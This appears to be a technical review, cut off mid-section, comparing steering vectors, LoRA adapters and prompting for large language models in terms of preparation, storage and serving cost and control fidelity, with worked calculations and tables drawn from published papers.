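# The trade-off between computational cost and control fidelity in steering large language models

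## Vectors, adapters and prompts: what they change, and what counts as cost and control

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers used to compute the next token from the text so far. Operators often want slightly different behaviour from what training produced, such as more formal answers, fewer refusals or replies in Italian. Retraining all the weights for each change takes a great deal of computation and produces another full-size model to store. Steering changes a finished model's behaviour while it runs, without retraining all its weights.

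An operator can steer a model by writing an instruction into the prompt, switching on a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, or adding a steering vector to the model's internal state. The adapter is a small trained add-on to the weights, and the vector is a fixed list of numbers. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses "steering" only for vectors, but the wider sense is more useful for comparing methods. Adapters are usually said to give more precise control than vectors but to need much more computation. Whether that is right depends a good deal on how one measures computation and precision.

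### One token through one layer

Take the text "Please send the report" and follow the token "report". The model looks the token up in a table and gets a list of numbers, typically a few thousand of them. This list is the token's hidden state, also known as its activation, and it changes as it passes through a stack of layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of ways to intervene inside language models, describe a layer as two additions. With h for the hidden state, and leaving out some rescaling steps as they do:

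h_mid = h + attention(h)

h_next = h_mid + feedforward(h_mid)

The attention block gives "report" information from the other tokens. It computes a query from the hidden state of "report" and compares it with a key for each token so far. The better the match, the more of that token's value (another list of numbers) goes into the block's output. The feed-forward block then processes "report" alone. It multiplies the hidden state by one weight matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

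Both blocks add their outputs to the hidden state rather than overwriting it, and the running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

### Where the methods act

A steering vector is one more term in that running total. At a chosen layer the operator replaces the hidden state h with

h' = h + αv

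where v is a list of numbers as long as h and α is the steering strength. At α = 0 the model is back to normal, and a negative α pushes away from the behaviour. The vector v is the same for "report", for "Please", and for every request that anyone sends.

A LoRA adapter changes a weight matrix instead, for example one of those in the attention or feed-forward blocks:

W' = W + BA

Here W is the original matrix, and A and B are two much smaller trained matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 4, A has four rows and B has four columns, and together they hold 32,768 numbers. For an input x, the output is W'x = Wx + B(Ax). Multiplying x by A gives four numbers, and B uses each one to scale a direction that is added to the output. The rank is the number of independent directions that the update can read from the input and write to the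 output.

An adapter also adds directions to the model's state, but in amounts that depend on the input. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) writes the adapter's contribution as a sum of steering directions, each with its own input-dependent strength, so "Report" and "Please" can get quite different shifts. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) compares a trained vector, which adds the same shift to every token, with a LoRA adapter, which computes a new shift for each token. The paper offers the hypothesis that using a constant shift limits what trained vectors can achieve.

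An activation adapter sits where the vector sits and varies like the LoRA update:

h' = h + f(h)

The function f is small and trained. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) is one family of such functions. A simpler case is a vector whose strength adjusts automatically, f(h) = g(h)·αv, where a small classifier computes g(h), a number between 0 and 1, from the hidden state. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate of this kind so that the intervention is strong only where the text requires it.

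The families overlap. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) treats a change to the activations as a rank-1 LoRA update confined to a single direction. But the plain steering vector is the only one of these methods whose shift cannot vary with the input, and this difference matters in practice.

### Prompting, the baseline

A prompt changes the model's input but leaves its weights and equations as they are. If the operator puts "Answer in a formal tone" ahead of the user's text, those words become tokens with their own keys and values, and the token "report" can attend to them like any others. The instruction therefore reaches the hidden state through the attention block, and its effect depends on the rest of the text.

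Prompting needs no training run and no access to the model's internals, so a vector or an adapter has to offer something more to be worth using. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compare 23 methods and include two prompting baselines: a fixed instruction that names the concept, and a short context that another language model writes for it. None of the activation methods they tested showed more of the target behaviour than the second baseline without also doing more damage elsewhere.

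As Yang and colleagues point out, prompting has no explicit setting for making a behaviour a little stronger or weaker, which limits the operator's control. The operator can write "slightly formal" or "extremely formal" but cannot set how the model interprets those adverbs.

### Why an adapter counts as run-time control

A method counts as run-time if the operator can apply its change to one request and leave it off the next. The literature usually classes LoRA as fine-tuning, which suggests a permanent change made once. LoRA does require training beforehand, but steering vectors also have to be computed beforehand, and they are still called a run-time method.

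An operator can merge a LoRA adapter into the model by computing W + BA once. The model then runs as fast as before, but every request gets the changed behaviour. Alternatively, the operator can keep A and B separate and compute B(Ax) alongside Wx only for requests that need it. One copy of the base model can then give one customer a formal answer and the next an ordinary one. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) therefore groups rank-4 adapters with steering vectors, as lightweight objects for intervening while the model runs.

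Adapters can have a strength setting too. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, describe the standard recipe, which multiplies each adapter's update by its own number and adds the results:

ΔW = s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂ + … + sₙΔWₙ

Setting s₁ to 0.5 applies half of the first update, but the text won't necessarily be half as formal, because the update passes through non-linear layers before reaching the output. The same caution applies to α.

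### Making a vector for a formal tone

The formula h' = h + αv does not specify how to obtain v. Some researchers train it by gradient descent, much as they would an adapter. Difference-in-means, which needs no gradient training, takes the least compute of the common methods.

For a formal tone it goes roughly like this. Collect a set of questions and write two answers to each, one formal and one casual, with the same content. Run the model over all the answers and record the hidden states at one layer. Average those from the formal answers, average those from the casual answers, and subtract the second average from the first:

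v = μ(formal) − μ(casual)

In a made-up example where hidden states have three numbers, the formal average is (2.0, 0.5, −1.0) and the casual average is (0.8, 0.4, −1.0), so v = (1.2, 0.1, 0). At a strength of 2, a hidden state of (1.0, 0.2, 0.3) becomes (3.4, 0.4, 0.3).

Pairing the answers makes this work. Whatever the two sets share, such as the topics of the questions, mostly cancels in the subtraction, but every systematic difference remains, including unwanted ones. If the formal answers also happen to be longer, v will partly represent length as well as formality, and the subtraction can't separate the two. Yang and colleagues use 72 pairs for each concept and have both answers in a pair respond to the same instruction, which removes some of this contamination but can't remove all of it.

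Hu and colleagues introduced LoRA in 2021, and Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition in 2023. Activation addition takes the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Later work averaged this difference over many pairs of prompts to get steadier vectors.

### What counts as cost

*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) divides the cost of activation steering into one-time training, setup for each new concept, and overhead for each generated token. It adds a warning that methods which look light during generation often carry substantial costs earlier on. For a comparison that takes in adapters and prompts, it helps to count storage and tuning as well:

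- Preparation is the data and computation that go in before anyone can steer the behaviour. Difference-in-means needs contrasting examples and some runs of the model over them. LoRA needs training examples and gradient training. Even a prompt has what *Beyond Steering Vector* calls a hidden setup cost, because somebody, or some other model, has to write it.
- Storage is what the operator keeps for each behaviour. A vector for one layer with 4,096-number hidden states is 4,096 numbers. A rank-4 adapter on one square matrix in each of 32 layers comes to about a million, which is far more than the vector and still tiny next to the model. A prompt is a few lines of text.
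- Serving is the extra memory, arithmetic and delay each time the steered model runs. A vector costs one addition per number in the hidden state. An unmerged adapter costs two small matrix multiplications for each matrix it modifies, and a merged one costs nothing extra. A prompt lengthens the input, and its keys and values take up room in the KV cache, the store of earlier tokens' keys and values that the model consults as it writes.
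- Tuning is the search for settings that work: the layer and strength for a vector, the rank and learning rate for an adapter, the wording for a prompt.

Tuning is part of preparation, but it is easy to leave out when counting compute. For vectors it may be a large share, since a vector that took minutes to compute could still take hours to tune. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* notes wide agreement that results are highly sensitive to the strength, and that a single value across varied inputs often does poorly. Finding a good value ordinarily requires generating full answers at each candidate strength and grading them. The paper proposes shortening this search by predicting success or failure before the model has finished writing.

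Which of these costs matters most depends on the operator's workload. An operator who applies one behaviour to millions of requests will care mainly about serving, because the training of an adapter can be spread over all of them. For someone trying a hundred behaviours once each, serving hardly matters compared with preparation and tuning.

### What counts as control

Control fidelity is how closely the output shows the intended behaviour, to the intended degree, with nothing else changed. A method can meet some of these requirements while failing others.

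Yang and colleagues use their evaluation suite, SteerScope, to measure the most basic aspects of control separately. A language model judge scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: whether the behaviour is present, whether the answer addresses the user's request, and how fluent it is. For example, if a user of the formal-tone vector asks for a lentil soup recipe and gets a formal letter with no recipe, the answer scores 2 for the behaviour and 0 for addressing the request.

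The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, 3/(1/C + 1/I + 1/F), where C, I and F stand for presence, obedience and fluency. This follows an earlier benchmark, AxBench. The result is zero if any score is zero, so the courtly letter, at (2, 0, 2), gets 0, where an ordinary average would have given it 1.33. This seems right for measuring control, since a perfectly formal answer to the wrong question isn't what the user wanted. But a low overall score doesn't show what went wrong, so the separate scores are worth keeping.

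Checking that "nothing else changed" means checking more than obedience and fluency. The same suite also tests whether steering harms knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness and resistance to misuse, among other things. A method can cause harm by acting on inputs that need no correction. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues make this complaint about vectors with one global strength, which push on every input and make the model worse at ordinary work.

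Graded control requires that half the steering strength give roughly half the effect. Yang and colleagues list adjustable strength as an advantage of activation steering. *DIAL* (2026), which introduces an adapter trained at several levels of adherence to an instruction, argues that activation steering methods are not fine-grained at all, because they learn only from examples that either follow the instruction or don't, with nothing in between. The two positions are partly compatible. The steering strength α is continuous, but only an experiment can show whether the text changes smoothly with it.

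The last requirement is combining several attributes, for instance making a response formal, brief and Italian at once. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports that simply adding the vectors fails to control several personality traits at once because the vectors interfere destructively. Kunda and colleagues also regard simultaneous control as an unsolved problem for existing activation methods, and they report that merging weight updates has worked better. Their own method aims to bring that advantage to vectors.

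### Ostermann and colleagues' comparison

Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, made one of the few attempts to rate all these methods on a common list. They argue that steering deserves a place beside fine-tuning and prompting as a way of adapting a model, and they rate each method on eight criteria. A plus means that published work commonly demonstrates the property, a minus that it systematically reports a limitation or a cost, and a zero that the evidence is mixed, thin or dependent on the task. These are their ratings for the methods that matter here, with ReFT standing for activation interventions trained by optimisation:

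| Criterion | Prompting | Difference-based vectors | LoRA | ReFT and similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability (stable results on similar inputs) | 0 | + | + | + |
| Generalisation (to settings absent from training) | 0 | 0 | + | + |
| Specificity (little spillover) | 0 | + | 0 | + |
| Compute efficiency | + | + | + | 0 |
| Data efficiency | + | + | 0 | 0 |
| Composability | + | 0 | + | 0 |
| Usability | + | 0 | − | 0 |
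| Reversibility | + | + | + | + |

The table does not fit the usual account well. LoRA and difference-based vectors get the same mark for compute efficiency, and the vectors score higher on specificity, the criterion closest to precision. LoRA does better on generalisation and composability, but it needs more data and is harder to set up.

These ratings support only tentative conclusions. Ostermann and colleagues call them "indicative rather than definitive" and state that they abstract from differences in performance, so two methods with the same mark may differ substantially in accuracy. Some of the marks also look doubtful. ReFT gets a zero for compute efficiency because its training takes about as much compute as that of other parameter-efficient methods, yet LoRA, which is one of those methods, gets a plus. LoRA also gets a plus for composability, based on work that combines independently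 trained adapters, although Ostermann and colleagues write in the main text that composing several adapters cleanly remains challenging.

The specificity row matters most for the trade-off, but its evidence is uneven. For vectors, it gives a measured loss of 2–4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. For LoRA, it includes only the observation that the method adapts a model at the level of whole tasks, with a reference to the 2021 paper that introduced it. That describes LoRA's intended use but doesn't show how much training it on a single narrow behaviour affects the model's other behaviour.

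### The usual account as a hypothesis

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues give the usual account of the trade-off between cost and control. They rate vector arithmetic as low in cost, with moderate steering strength and moderate side effects, and targeted optimisation as high in cost, with high strength and low side effects. They recommend inference-time methods when low cost and easy deployment come first, and weight updates when control must be stronger and more persistent.

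However, the categories don't quite match the contrast between vectors and adapters. "Targeted optimisation" covers localised weight updates in general, including edits to single facts and training that changes only selected neurons. Many of these methods add a term to the training objective to protect the model's other abilities, which ordinary LoRA training need not include. Part of the low side-effect rating may come from that term rather than from updating weights.

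*Steering at the Source* (2026) similarly says that steering needs much less computation than fine-tuning but makes the text less coherent. Others reject the trade-off. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a review of more than 130 papers, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) list negligible added computation at inference, precise control and low impact on capabilities among the advantages of working on a model's internal representations. Their category is also broad, since it includes some methods that end by training an adapter.

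Precision in steering can mean matching the target behavior closely or leaving other behavior unchanged. In *Personality Manipulation as a Cognitive Probe in Large Language Models*, trained adapters matched the target personality most closely but degraded performance on other tasks, while prompting gave strong alignment with little loss of capability. In that study, adapters were the most precise method only in the first sense.

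The usual account predicts that moving from a vector to an adapter increases the resources needed for preparation, storage, serving and tuning, and in return improves the presence of the behaviour, obedience to the request, fluency, graded control and combination, all together. This is a strong claim, and it could easily be right about some of these and wrong about others. A merged adapter is already an exception, because it adds no arithmetic to serving.

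## What each method costs to prepare, store and run

Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in 2024, is a good size for estimating the compute and memory each method needs, since many steering experiments use it or a close relative. It has 32 layers, and its hidden states are 4,096 numbers long. Its roughly 8 billion weights take up about 16 GB at 16 bits (2 bytes) each.

### The size of one behaviour

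A steering vector for one layer has 4,096 numbers, so it takes 4,096 × 2 = 8,192 bytes, or about 8 kB.

The adapter needs more bookkeeping. On a matrix that turns m numbers into n numbers, a LoRA adapter of rank r has r × m numbers in A and r × n in B, or r(m + n) altogether. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has seven matrices that an adapter can modify. Four are in the attention block, where they compute the queries, keys and values and bring the result back to the residual stream. The other three are in the feed-forward block, whose internal width is 14,336. A token's query has 4,096 numbers, made up of 32 "heads" of 128 numbers that each do their own comparison. Keys and values have only 8 heads, so they are 1,024 numbers long. Here is m + n for each matrix:

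- query and output matrices: 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192 each
- key and value matrices: 4,096 + 1,024 = 5,120 each
- three feed-forward matrices: 4,096 + 14,336 = 18,432 each

The total is 81,920 per layer. Multiplying this by a rank of 8 and by 32 layers gives 20,971,520 numbers, which is 0.26% of the model's weights and takes 42 MB to store.

A prompt is stored in the KV cache. Its keys and values come to 2 × 1,024 × 32 = 65,536 numbers per token, or 131 kB, so a 100-token instruction takes 13 MB. A rank-8 adapter is as large as the cache for a 320-token prompt.

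| Method | Numbers per behaviour | One behaviour | 1,000 behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector at one layer | 4,096 | 8 kB | 8 MB |
| 100-token prompt, in the KV cache | 6,553,600 | 13 MB | 13 GB |
| Rank-8 adapter on all seven matrices | 20,971,520 | 42 MB | 42 GB |

A thousand vectors take up less space than one adapter. A thousand adapters take up more than two and a half times as much space as the model, but they would still fit beside it on a GPU with 80 GB of memory, leaving about 22 GB for all users' KV caches. The operator can also keep adapters on disk or in the computer's main memory until a request needs one, though loading it then adds some delay. Prompts can be stored as text, at a few hundred bytes each, and the model can recompute their keys and values.

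### Wu's case that the differences are negligible

In *On representation steering*, Zhengxuan Wu (2025) argues that these differences hardly matter in long conversations. He objects to calling steering vectors "very cheap" without comparing them with a prompt. He measures the memory each method needs as a share of the whole conversation's KV cache, and its arithmetic as a share of what the model already does to produce a token. All the shares are small, and the prompt's share shrinks as conversations get longer. Wu concludes that a convincing case for vectors or adapters as alternatives to prompting should take computational efficiency into account. He also notes that users can attack a prompt and override it.

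Some of his inputs are too small. He sets the key and value widths of a typical 7-billion-parameter model to 64, the width of one narrow head. Llama-3.1-8B stores 1,024 numbers for each, so his KV cache is sixteen times too small and anything he divides by it is sixteen times too large. The prompt's share of memory is unaffected because the widths cancel out. He also puts the LoRA adapter on only one matrix in one layer. An adapter on all seven matrices in all 32 layers is 320 times as large.

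The prompt's arithmetic has a different problem. For a 50-token prompt in a conversation of 16,384 tokens, Wu's text gives an overhead of 0.0001% and his table gives 0.008%. His formula gives neither:

50 × 192 / (16,384 × 192 + 4 × 4,096²) = 0.00014, or 0.014%

The figure in the text appears to be this fraction before conversion to a percentage. The table must come from a different calculation, since at 512 tokens it gives 0.20% while the formula still gives 0.014%. The formula also omits the feed-forward block, which accounts for most of the computation in a short conversation.

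To produce a token, Llama-3.1-8B uses each weight in its layers and output matrix once, which takes about 7.5 billion multiplications. Attending to one earlier token takes 2 × 4,096 multiplications in each of 32 layers, or about 262,000. A 100-token prompt therefore adds 26 million multiplications to every token the model writes, and the rank-8 adapter adds 21 million, one for each of its weights. The table compares Wu's figures with those recalculated this way for a conversation of 4,096 tokens.

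| Overhead at 4,096 tokens | Wu's figure | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Vector, memory | 0.02% | 0.0015% |
| 100-token prompt, memory | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Rank-8 adapter, memory | 0.39% | 7.8% |
| Vector, arithmetic | 0.00019% | 0.00005% |
| 100-token prompt, arithmetic | 0.06% | 0.31% |
| Rank-8 adapter, arithmetic | 0.003% | 0.24% |

Wu's conclusion about arithmetic still holds, since every figure is still well under 1%. But he ranks the adapter below the prompt in memory use, when a typical adapter uses about three times as much memory as the prompt. That comparison is not quite fair to the adapter, because all the conversations that need it share one copy, while the KV cache grows with each new conversation.

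The calculation also leaves out prefill, the stage in which the model processes the whole input before writing anything. Putting a 100-token instruction before a 20-token question makes the input six times as long. Serving software can avoid most of the repeated work by storing the instruction's keys and values and reusing them for later requests.

But the larger difficulty is that multiplications are a poor guide to how long anything takes on a GPU, and this affects adapters most.

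### Merging an adapter, or keeping it separate

*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review of LoRA methods, notes that merged adapters add no delay, while prefix tuning adds trained entries to the KV cache. But according to the review, LoRA's main advantage in serving is that many tasks can share one base model, which requires leaving the adapters unmerged.

Keeping an adapter separate from the model can slow generation substantially. *CoLT-Drive* (2026) adapts a model with about 2 billion parameters to a driving task and reports its speed on an H100, a data-centre GPU, handling one request at a time. The model produced 33.4 tokens per second with nothing attached and 21.0 with an unmerged rank-48 adapter, a loss of 37%, although the adapter added less than 1% to the parameter count. Merging the adapter should recover nearly all of the lost speed.

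Merging the adapter a request needs just before running it takes about as much arithmetic as writing seven tokens, for Llama-3.1-8B at rank 8. Computing BA takes 8 multiplications for each of the roughly 7 billion weights in the model's layers, or 56 billion in total, and the number grows in proportion to the rank. *Forecasting LLM Inference Performance via Hardware-Agnostic Analytical Modeling* (2025) estimates that one merge at rank 128 takes 1.67 trillion operations for Llama2-7B, an older model of similar size. It also estimates that merging continually while serving delays the first token of an answer by more than 50% when the prompt is short. Both figures are modelled, but the operation count agrees with a direct calculation.

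Merging also prevents requests for different behaviours, such as a formal answer and a casual one, from running in the same batch, because a merged model has only one behaviour. Batching is the main reason that serving a large model is affordable. The GPU has to read all of the weights, about 16 GB, from memory to generate a token, but it can read them once to generate a token for each of 256 requests in a batch.

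A third problem arises when the operator has compressed the model to 8 or 4 bits per weight, as many now do. Tran and Yu (2026) explain in *EpiLoRA* that the weights of such a model can take only a limited set of widely spaced values. If the adapter changes a weight by less than half the gap between two values, rounding restores the original weight, so merging a subtle adapter to save time can erase some or all of its effect.

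### Why a small adapter causes a noticeable delay

Tran and Yu measured how much one rank-64 adapter slows down Qwen3-8B, a model about the size of Llama-3.1-8B, when it serves a single request. The adapter increased the delay by 16% with 16-bit weights, 26% with 8-bit weights and 43% with 4-bit weights, although a rank-64 adapter adds only about 2% to the model's arithmetic.

Most of the delay comes from the time the GPU takes to start and finish each kernel, a small program it runs, however little that kernel computes. For every matrix that an adapter modifies, vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, runs one kernel to multiply the input by A, then waits for it to finish before running another to multiply the result by B and add it to the output. On an H100, these two kernels take about 13 microseconds per matrix multiplication, including about one microsecond to read A and B. Compressing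 the model speeds up the main multiplication but not the adapter's kernels, so the adapter takes up a larger share of the total time.

Tran and Yu's EpiLoRA removes most of this waiting. The main multiplication doesn't need the adapter's contribution until it writes its output, so EpiLoRA multiplies by A while the GPU is still reading the main weights, then adds B's part in the final stage of the main kernel. For one layer of Qwen3-8B on an H100, this reduced the time added by the adapter from 53 to 12 microseconds, compared with about 120 for the layer's own multiplications. On an L40S, the added time fell only from 97 to 46 microseconds. When 8- and 9-billion-parameter models generated whole answers on H100-class GPUs, the time per token was 12–24% lower than with vLLM's fastest configuration. The adapter's arithmetic was the same throughout, so a good part of the slowdown people have attributed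 to LoRA comes from the particular kernels used.

### Many adapters in one batch

Punica and S-LoRA, two systems published in 2024, made it practical to run requests with different adapters in the same batch. The GPU multiplies the whole batch by the shared weights, then handles each adapter's requests separately. Serving engines such as SGLang have since adopted the approach. SGLang's documentation, *LoRA Serving*, gives a default limit of 8 adapters per batch and advises a smaller one when memory is scarce, because the limit affects how much GPU memory the engine reserves.

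Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRazor*, measured how generation time changes beyond that number by varying how many different adapters a batch of 256 requests used. With 8 adapters, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model took 21.9 milliseconds to generate one token for every request. With 128, it took 48.8 milliseconds. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the time rose from 35.7 to 80.0 milliseconds. Going from 8 behaviours to 128 therefore more than doubled the time needed to generate the same amount of text.

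Some of this is also waste. vLLM gives each adapter enough GPU blocks for the whole batch. In a batch of 256 requests, an adapter that serves 10 needs one block of 16 rows but gets sixteen blocks, fifteen of which start and stop without doing any work. Li and colleagues sized the work to the requests present, grouping adapters with few requests separately from those with many. With 128 adapters, this made vLLM 2.3 to 2.4 times as fast without skipping any of the adapters' calculations.

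The other change, which does affect the output, is to switch an adapter off partway through an answer and let the plain model finish. The adapter keeps some of its influence because it has already altered the keys and values of the earlier tokens. With both changes, serving was 2.6 times as fast for Llama and 3.0 times as fast for Mistral. Accuracy over four tasks fell by 1.8 percentage points on average, but the drop varied a good deal. On science questions, using the adapter only while the model read the question, rather than throughout, lowered the score from 92.9% to 85.9% for Mistral and from 90.0% to 52.6% for Llama.

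Both vLLM and LoRazor handled more requests per second when 24 of the 128 adapters received about 80% of the requests than when traffic was spread evenly. An operator with a few popular behaviours and many rare ones will see less of a slowdown than these figures show.

When a model is split across several GPUs, the GPUs have to exchange partial results, and ordinary adapters add to that traffic. *Block-Diagonal LoRA for Eliminating Communication Overhead in Tensor Parallel LoRA Serving* (2025) gives the adapter matrices a structure that avoids the extra traffic. In one test with Llama-3.1-8B on four GPUs, this reduced the time for a full answer from 1.43 to 1.15 seconds, with nearly the same number of adapter parameters. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward blocks, needed another special kernel for adapters, according to a vLLM post (2026)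 on serving dozens of fine-tuned models.

Switching to an ordinary adapter in the middle of a conversation also takes extra computation, because the adapter changes the keys and values of every token it processes. The adapted model therefore can't reuse the plain model's cache and must process the conversation again. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) uses a variant of LoRA that can reuse the base model's cache, mainly for pipelines where one adapter checks another model's answer. A steering vector invalidates less of the cache than an ordinary adapter does. If it is added at layer 16, it changes the keys and values only from layer 17 onward.

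### The measured speed of steering vectors

Early steering software was slow, even though adding 4,096 numbers to a hidden state should take almost no time. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) built EasySteer, a steering tool that runs inside vLLM, and compared it with three earlier tools built on the Transformers library, which researchers like for its flexibility. They added a vector at all 28 layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The vectors contained only zeros, so that answers would be the same length with every tool.

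When applying the same addition to long answers written in batches, EasySteer produced 7,074 tokens per second, compared with 653 for pyreft and 317 for repeng, two earlier tools. That makes EasySteer 10.8 and 22.3 times as fast, respectively. On one long answer at a time, it was only 1.6 to 2.0 times as fast. Most of the speedup in batches therefore comes from how vLLM runs many requests together, and only a small part from anything specific to steering.

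Xu and colleagues also compared EasySteer with vLLM running without any steering:

| Steering in EasySteer | Speed lost, one short answer at a time | Speed lost, long answers in batches |
|---|---|---|
| One vector, one layer | 11% | 4% |
| One vector at every layer | 21% | 6% |
| Three vectors at every layer | 34% | 9% |

The arithmetic alone should cause a loss too small to measure, so nearly all of this loss must come from interrupting the model after a layer, checking which vector applies and passing the hidden state on. The same kind of overhead slows adapters down. The losses for a single request are also similar, at 11% for one vector in EasySteer and 16% for one rank-64 adapter on a 16-bit model in vLLM. The experiments used different models and GPUs, so they can't establish which method is faster, but they make it hard to claim that only adapters slow the model noticeably.

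There is much less evidence about steering very large models. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) reports steering models of up to 70 billion parameters across four GPUs with no loss of speed. But its table of speeds still contains a note to replace dummy values with measured results, so the claim needs an independent check.

### Preparing a behaviour

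Computing a difference-in-means vector takes one forward pass per example, and each pass only needs to run up to the chosen layer. Yang and colleagues used 72 pairs of answers for each concept. If each answer is 200 tokens long, the model processes about 29,000 tokens per concept, which a modern GPU can do in seconds.

Any training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each trained number should change. With the base weights fixed, this takes roughly as much computation as the forward pass, so training an adapter on every layer takes the computation of about two forward passes per example. Training a vector at layer 16 takes about one and a half, because the backward pass can stop halfway down the model. A difference-in-means vector needs little computation because it isn't trained, and a vector obtained by gradient descent loses most of that advantage.

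In *FineSteer*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the preparation of four methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. BiPO trains a single fixed vector from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The other three vary the intervention. AlphaSteer learns when to apply a ready-made refusal vector, and TruthFlow learns to compute a new vector for each question. Their own method, FineSteer, first checks how closely a question's hidden state resembles those of questions that need correcting. If the match is close enough, it blends several stored vectors and adds a small learned adjustment.

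| Method | What it trains | Training time | Memory | Delay per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiPO | One fixed vector | 8,951 s | Needed four GPUs | Not given |
| AlphaSteer | When to apply a given vector | 70 s | 27.5 GB | 40.38 ms |
| TruthFlow | A vector for each question | 156 s | 17.7 GB | 40.49 ms |
| FineSteer | Blend and adjustment for each question | 113 s | 16.2 GB | 40.43 ms |

BiPO produces the simplest result, a single vector, but took by far the longest to train, at about two and a half hours. It has to compute repeatedly how the vector changes the probability of whole answers, while FineSteer only learns to predict differences between hidden states that it has already recorded. The extra computation didn't make BiPO more precise. Both methods blocked nearly all of the attempts to trick a Llama-3.1-8B model into giving harmful answers (99.0% for BiPO and 98.1% for FineSteer),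 but BiPO's vector also made the model refuse harmless requests. The model complied with 8% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 91% under FineSteer. BiPO also reduced its score on school mathematics problems from 87% to 16%.

Weng and colleagues give no delay per token for the unsteered model, so the delay column shows that the three methods take about the same time as each other, but not how much time steering adds. They also used the Transformers library. At 40 milliseconds per token, the library's overhead could easily hide a difference between methods that would show up in faster software.

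AlphaSteer's 70 seconds doesn't include the time to make its refusal vector. AlphaSteer also needs 12,000 ordinary questions to learn when to stay inactive, though FineSteer did about as well with 2,000. Li and colleagues trained each of their adapters for LoRazor on between 5,000 and 10,200 examples. Those adapters had to learn tasks such as writing database queries, which takes much more learning than a change of tone, so the numbers don't show that an adapter always needs thousands of examples.

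Finding good settings also takes computation. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, point out that choosing a strength usually means generating hundreds of steered responses for every new vector, because a good strength for one vector may be wrong for another. Generating 300 responses of 200 tokens each produces 60,000 tokens, twice as many as the model processed to make the difference-in-means vector. Generating tokens is also much slower than processing existing text, because each new token has to wait for the one before. Trying eight layers as well raises the total to 480,000 tokens, at which point the "training-free" vector may have used as much GPU time as a small adapter. FineSteer also requires a search, since Weng and colleagues chose its strength from five candidates and picked some of its layers by experiment.

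An adapter needs little tuning of its strength because the operator normally uses it at the strength it was trained at. The operator still has to choose the rank and learning rate, but one good set of training settings can work for many behaviours on the same model.

Bao and colleagues also remove the search for steering strength when using vectors, by training the strength α together with the direction v. This is difficult because only the product αv affects the model. If α changes too fast, the steering becomes unstable, and if it changes too slowly, training effectively changes only v. They analyze how these quantities grow with the width n of the hidden state and derive a learning rate proportional to √n for α and to 1/√n for v. They start α at a multiple of √n (√n is 64 for Llama-3.1-8B) and the entries of v at around 1/√n. The remaining constants need tuning once for a given layer of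 a given model, and every later vector can reuse them. Because the method requires gradient training, each vector takes almost as much computation to prepare as an adapter.

Their vectors can also act on just a few prompt tokens. The KV cache then carries the effect forward, so steering adds no computation during generation. Wu makes the same observation about ReFT, which in its original form edits only prompt tokens.

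Even ten minutes of training is too long if each user types in a new behaviour and expects an immediate answer. Hypernetworks avoid this wait because they are trained once, in a long run that serves many behaviours, to output the vector or adapter for a behaviour from its description.

### Where the cost difference remains

If every request needs the same behaviour, the two methods take about the same compute to serve. The operator can merge the adapter into the model, or write the vector into it as a constant that one layer always adds, and neither will slow the model down much. Difference-in-means still takes less compute to prepare if the search for settings stays short.

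With many behaviours in use at once, the vector has an advantage that better software can't take away. To write one token for each request in a batch, the GPU has to read every adapter that the batch uses. Here is the extra reading per step for 256 requests to Llama-3.1-8B, on top of about 15 GB for the model's weights:

| Different behaviours in the batch | Vectors | Rank-8 adapters | 100-token prompts |
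|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 kB | 42 MB | 3.4 GB |
| 8 | 66 kB | 336 MB | 3.4 GB |
| 128 | 1 MB | 5.4 GB | 3.4 GB |

The amount of reading that prompts add depends on the number of requests, because each request has to attend to its own instruction, although some software can reduce this by reading a shared instruction once for several requests. The amount that adapters add depends on the number of different behaviours. With 8 behaviours, the adapters need a tenth as much reading as the prompts. With 128, they need more than the prompts and add over a third to the reading of the weights. Faster kernels like those by Li and colleagues and by Tran and Yu can get closer to these minimums, but going below them requires shrinking the adapters or switching them off early.

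The clearest difference in resource use between a vector and an adapter is how much memory must be held and read to keep many behaviours active at once. This difference depends on the adapter's size. The 42 MB figure is for an adapter with the common choice of rank 8 on every linear layer. A rank-1 adapter on a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 8,192 numbers and takes up 16 kB, only twice as much as the vector, and its effect can still vary with the input.

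## Theory: what a constant vector can and cannot copy from a weight update

Some behaviours benefit more than others from an adapter whose shift varies with the input. An adapter that makes every answer more formal may shift every token in nearly the same way, in which case a constant vector could replace it. But one that matches each user's tone has to shift different answers in different directions.

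### The average shift and the variation around it

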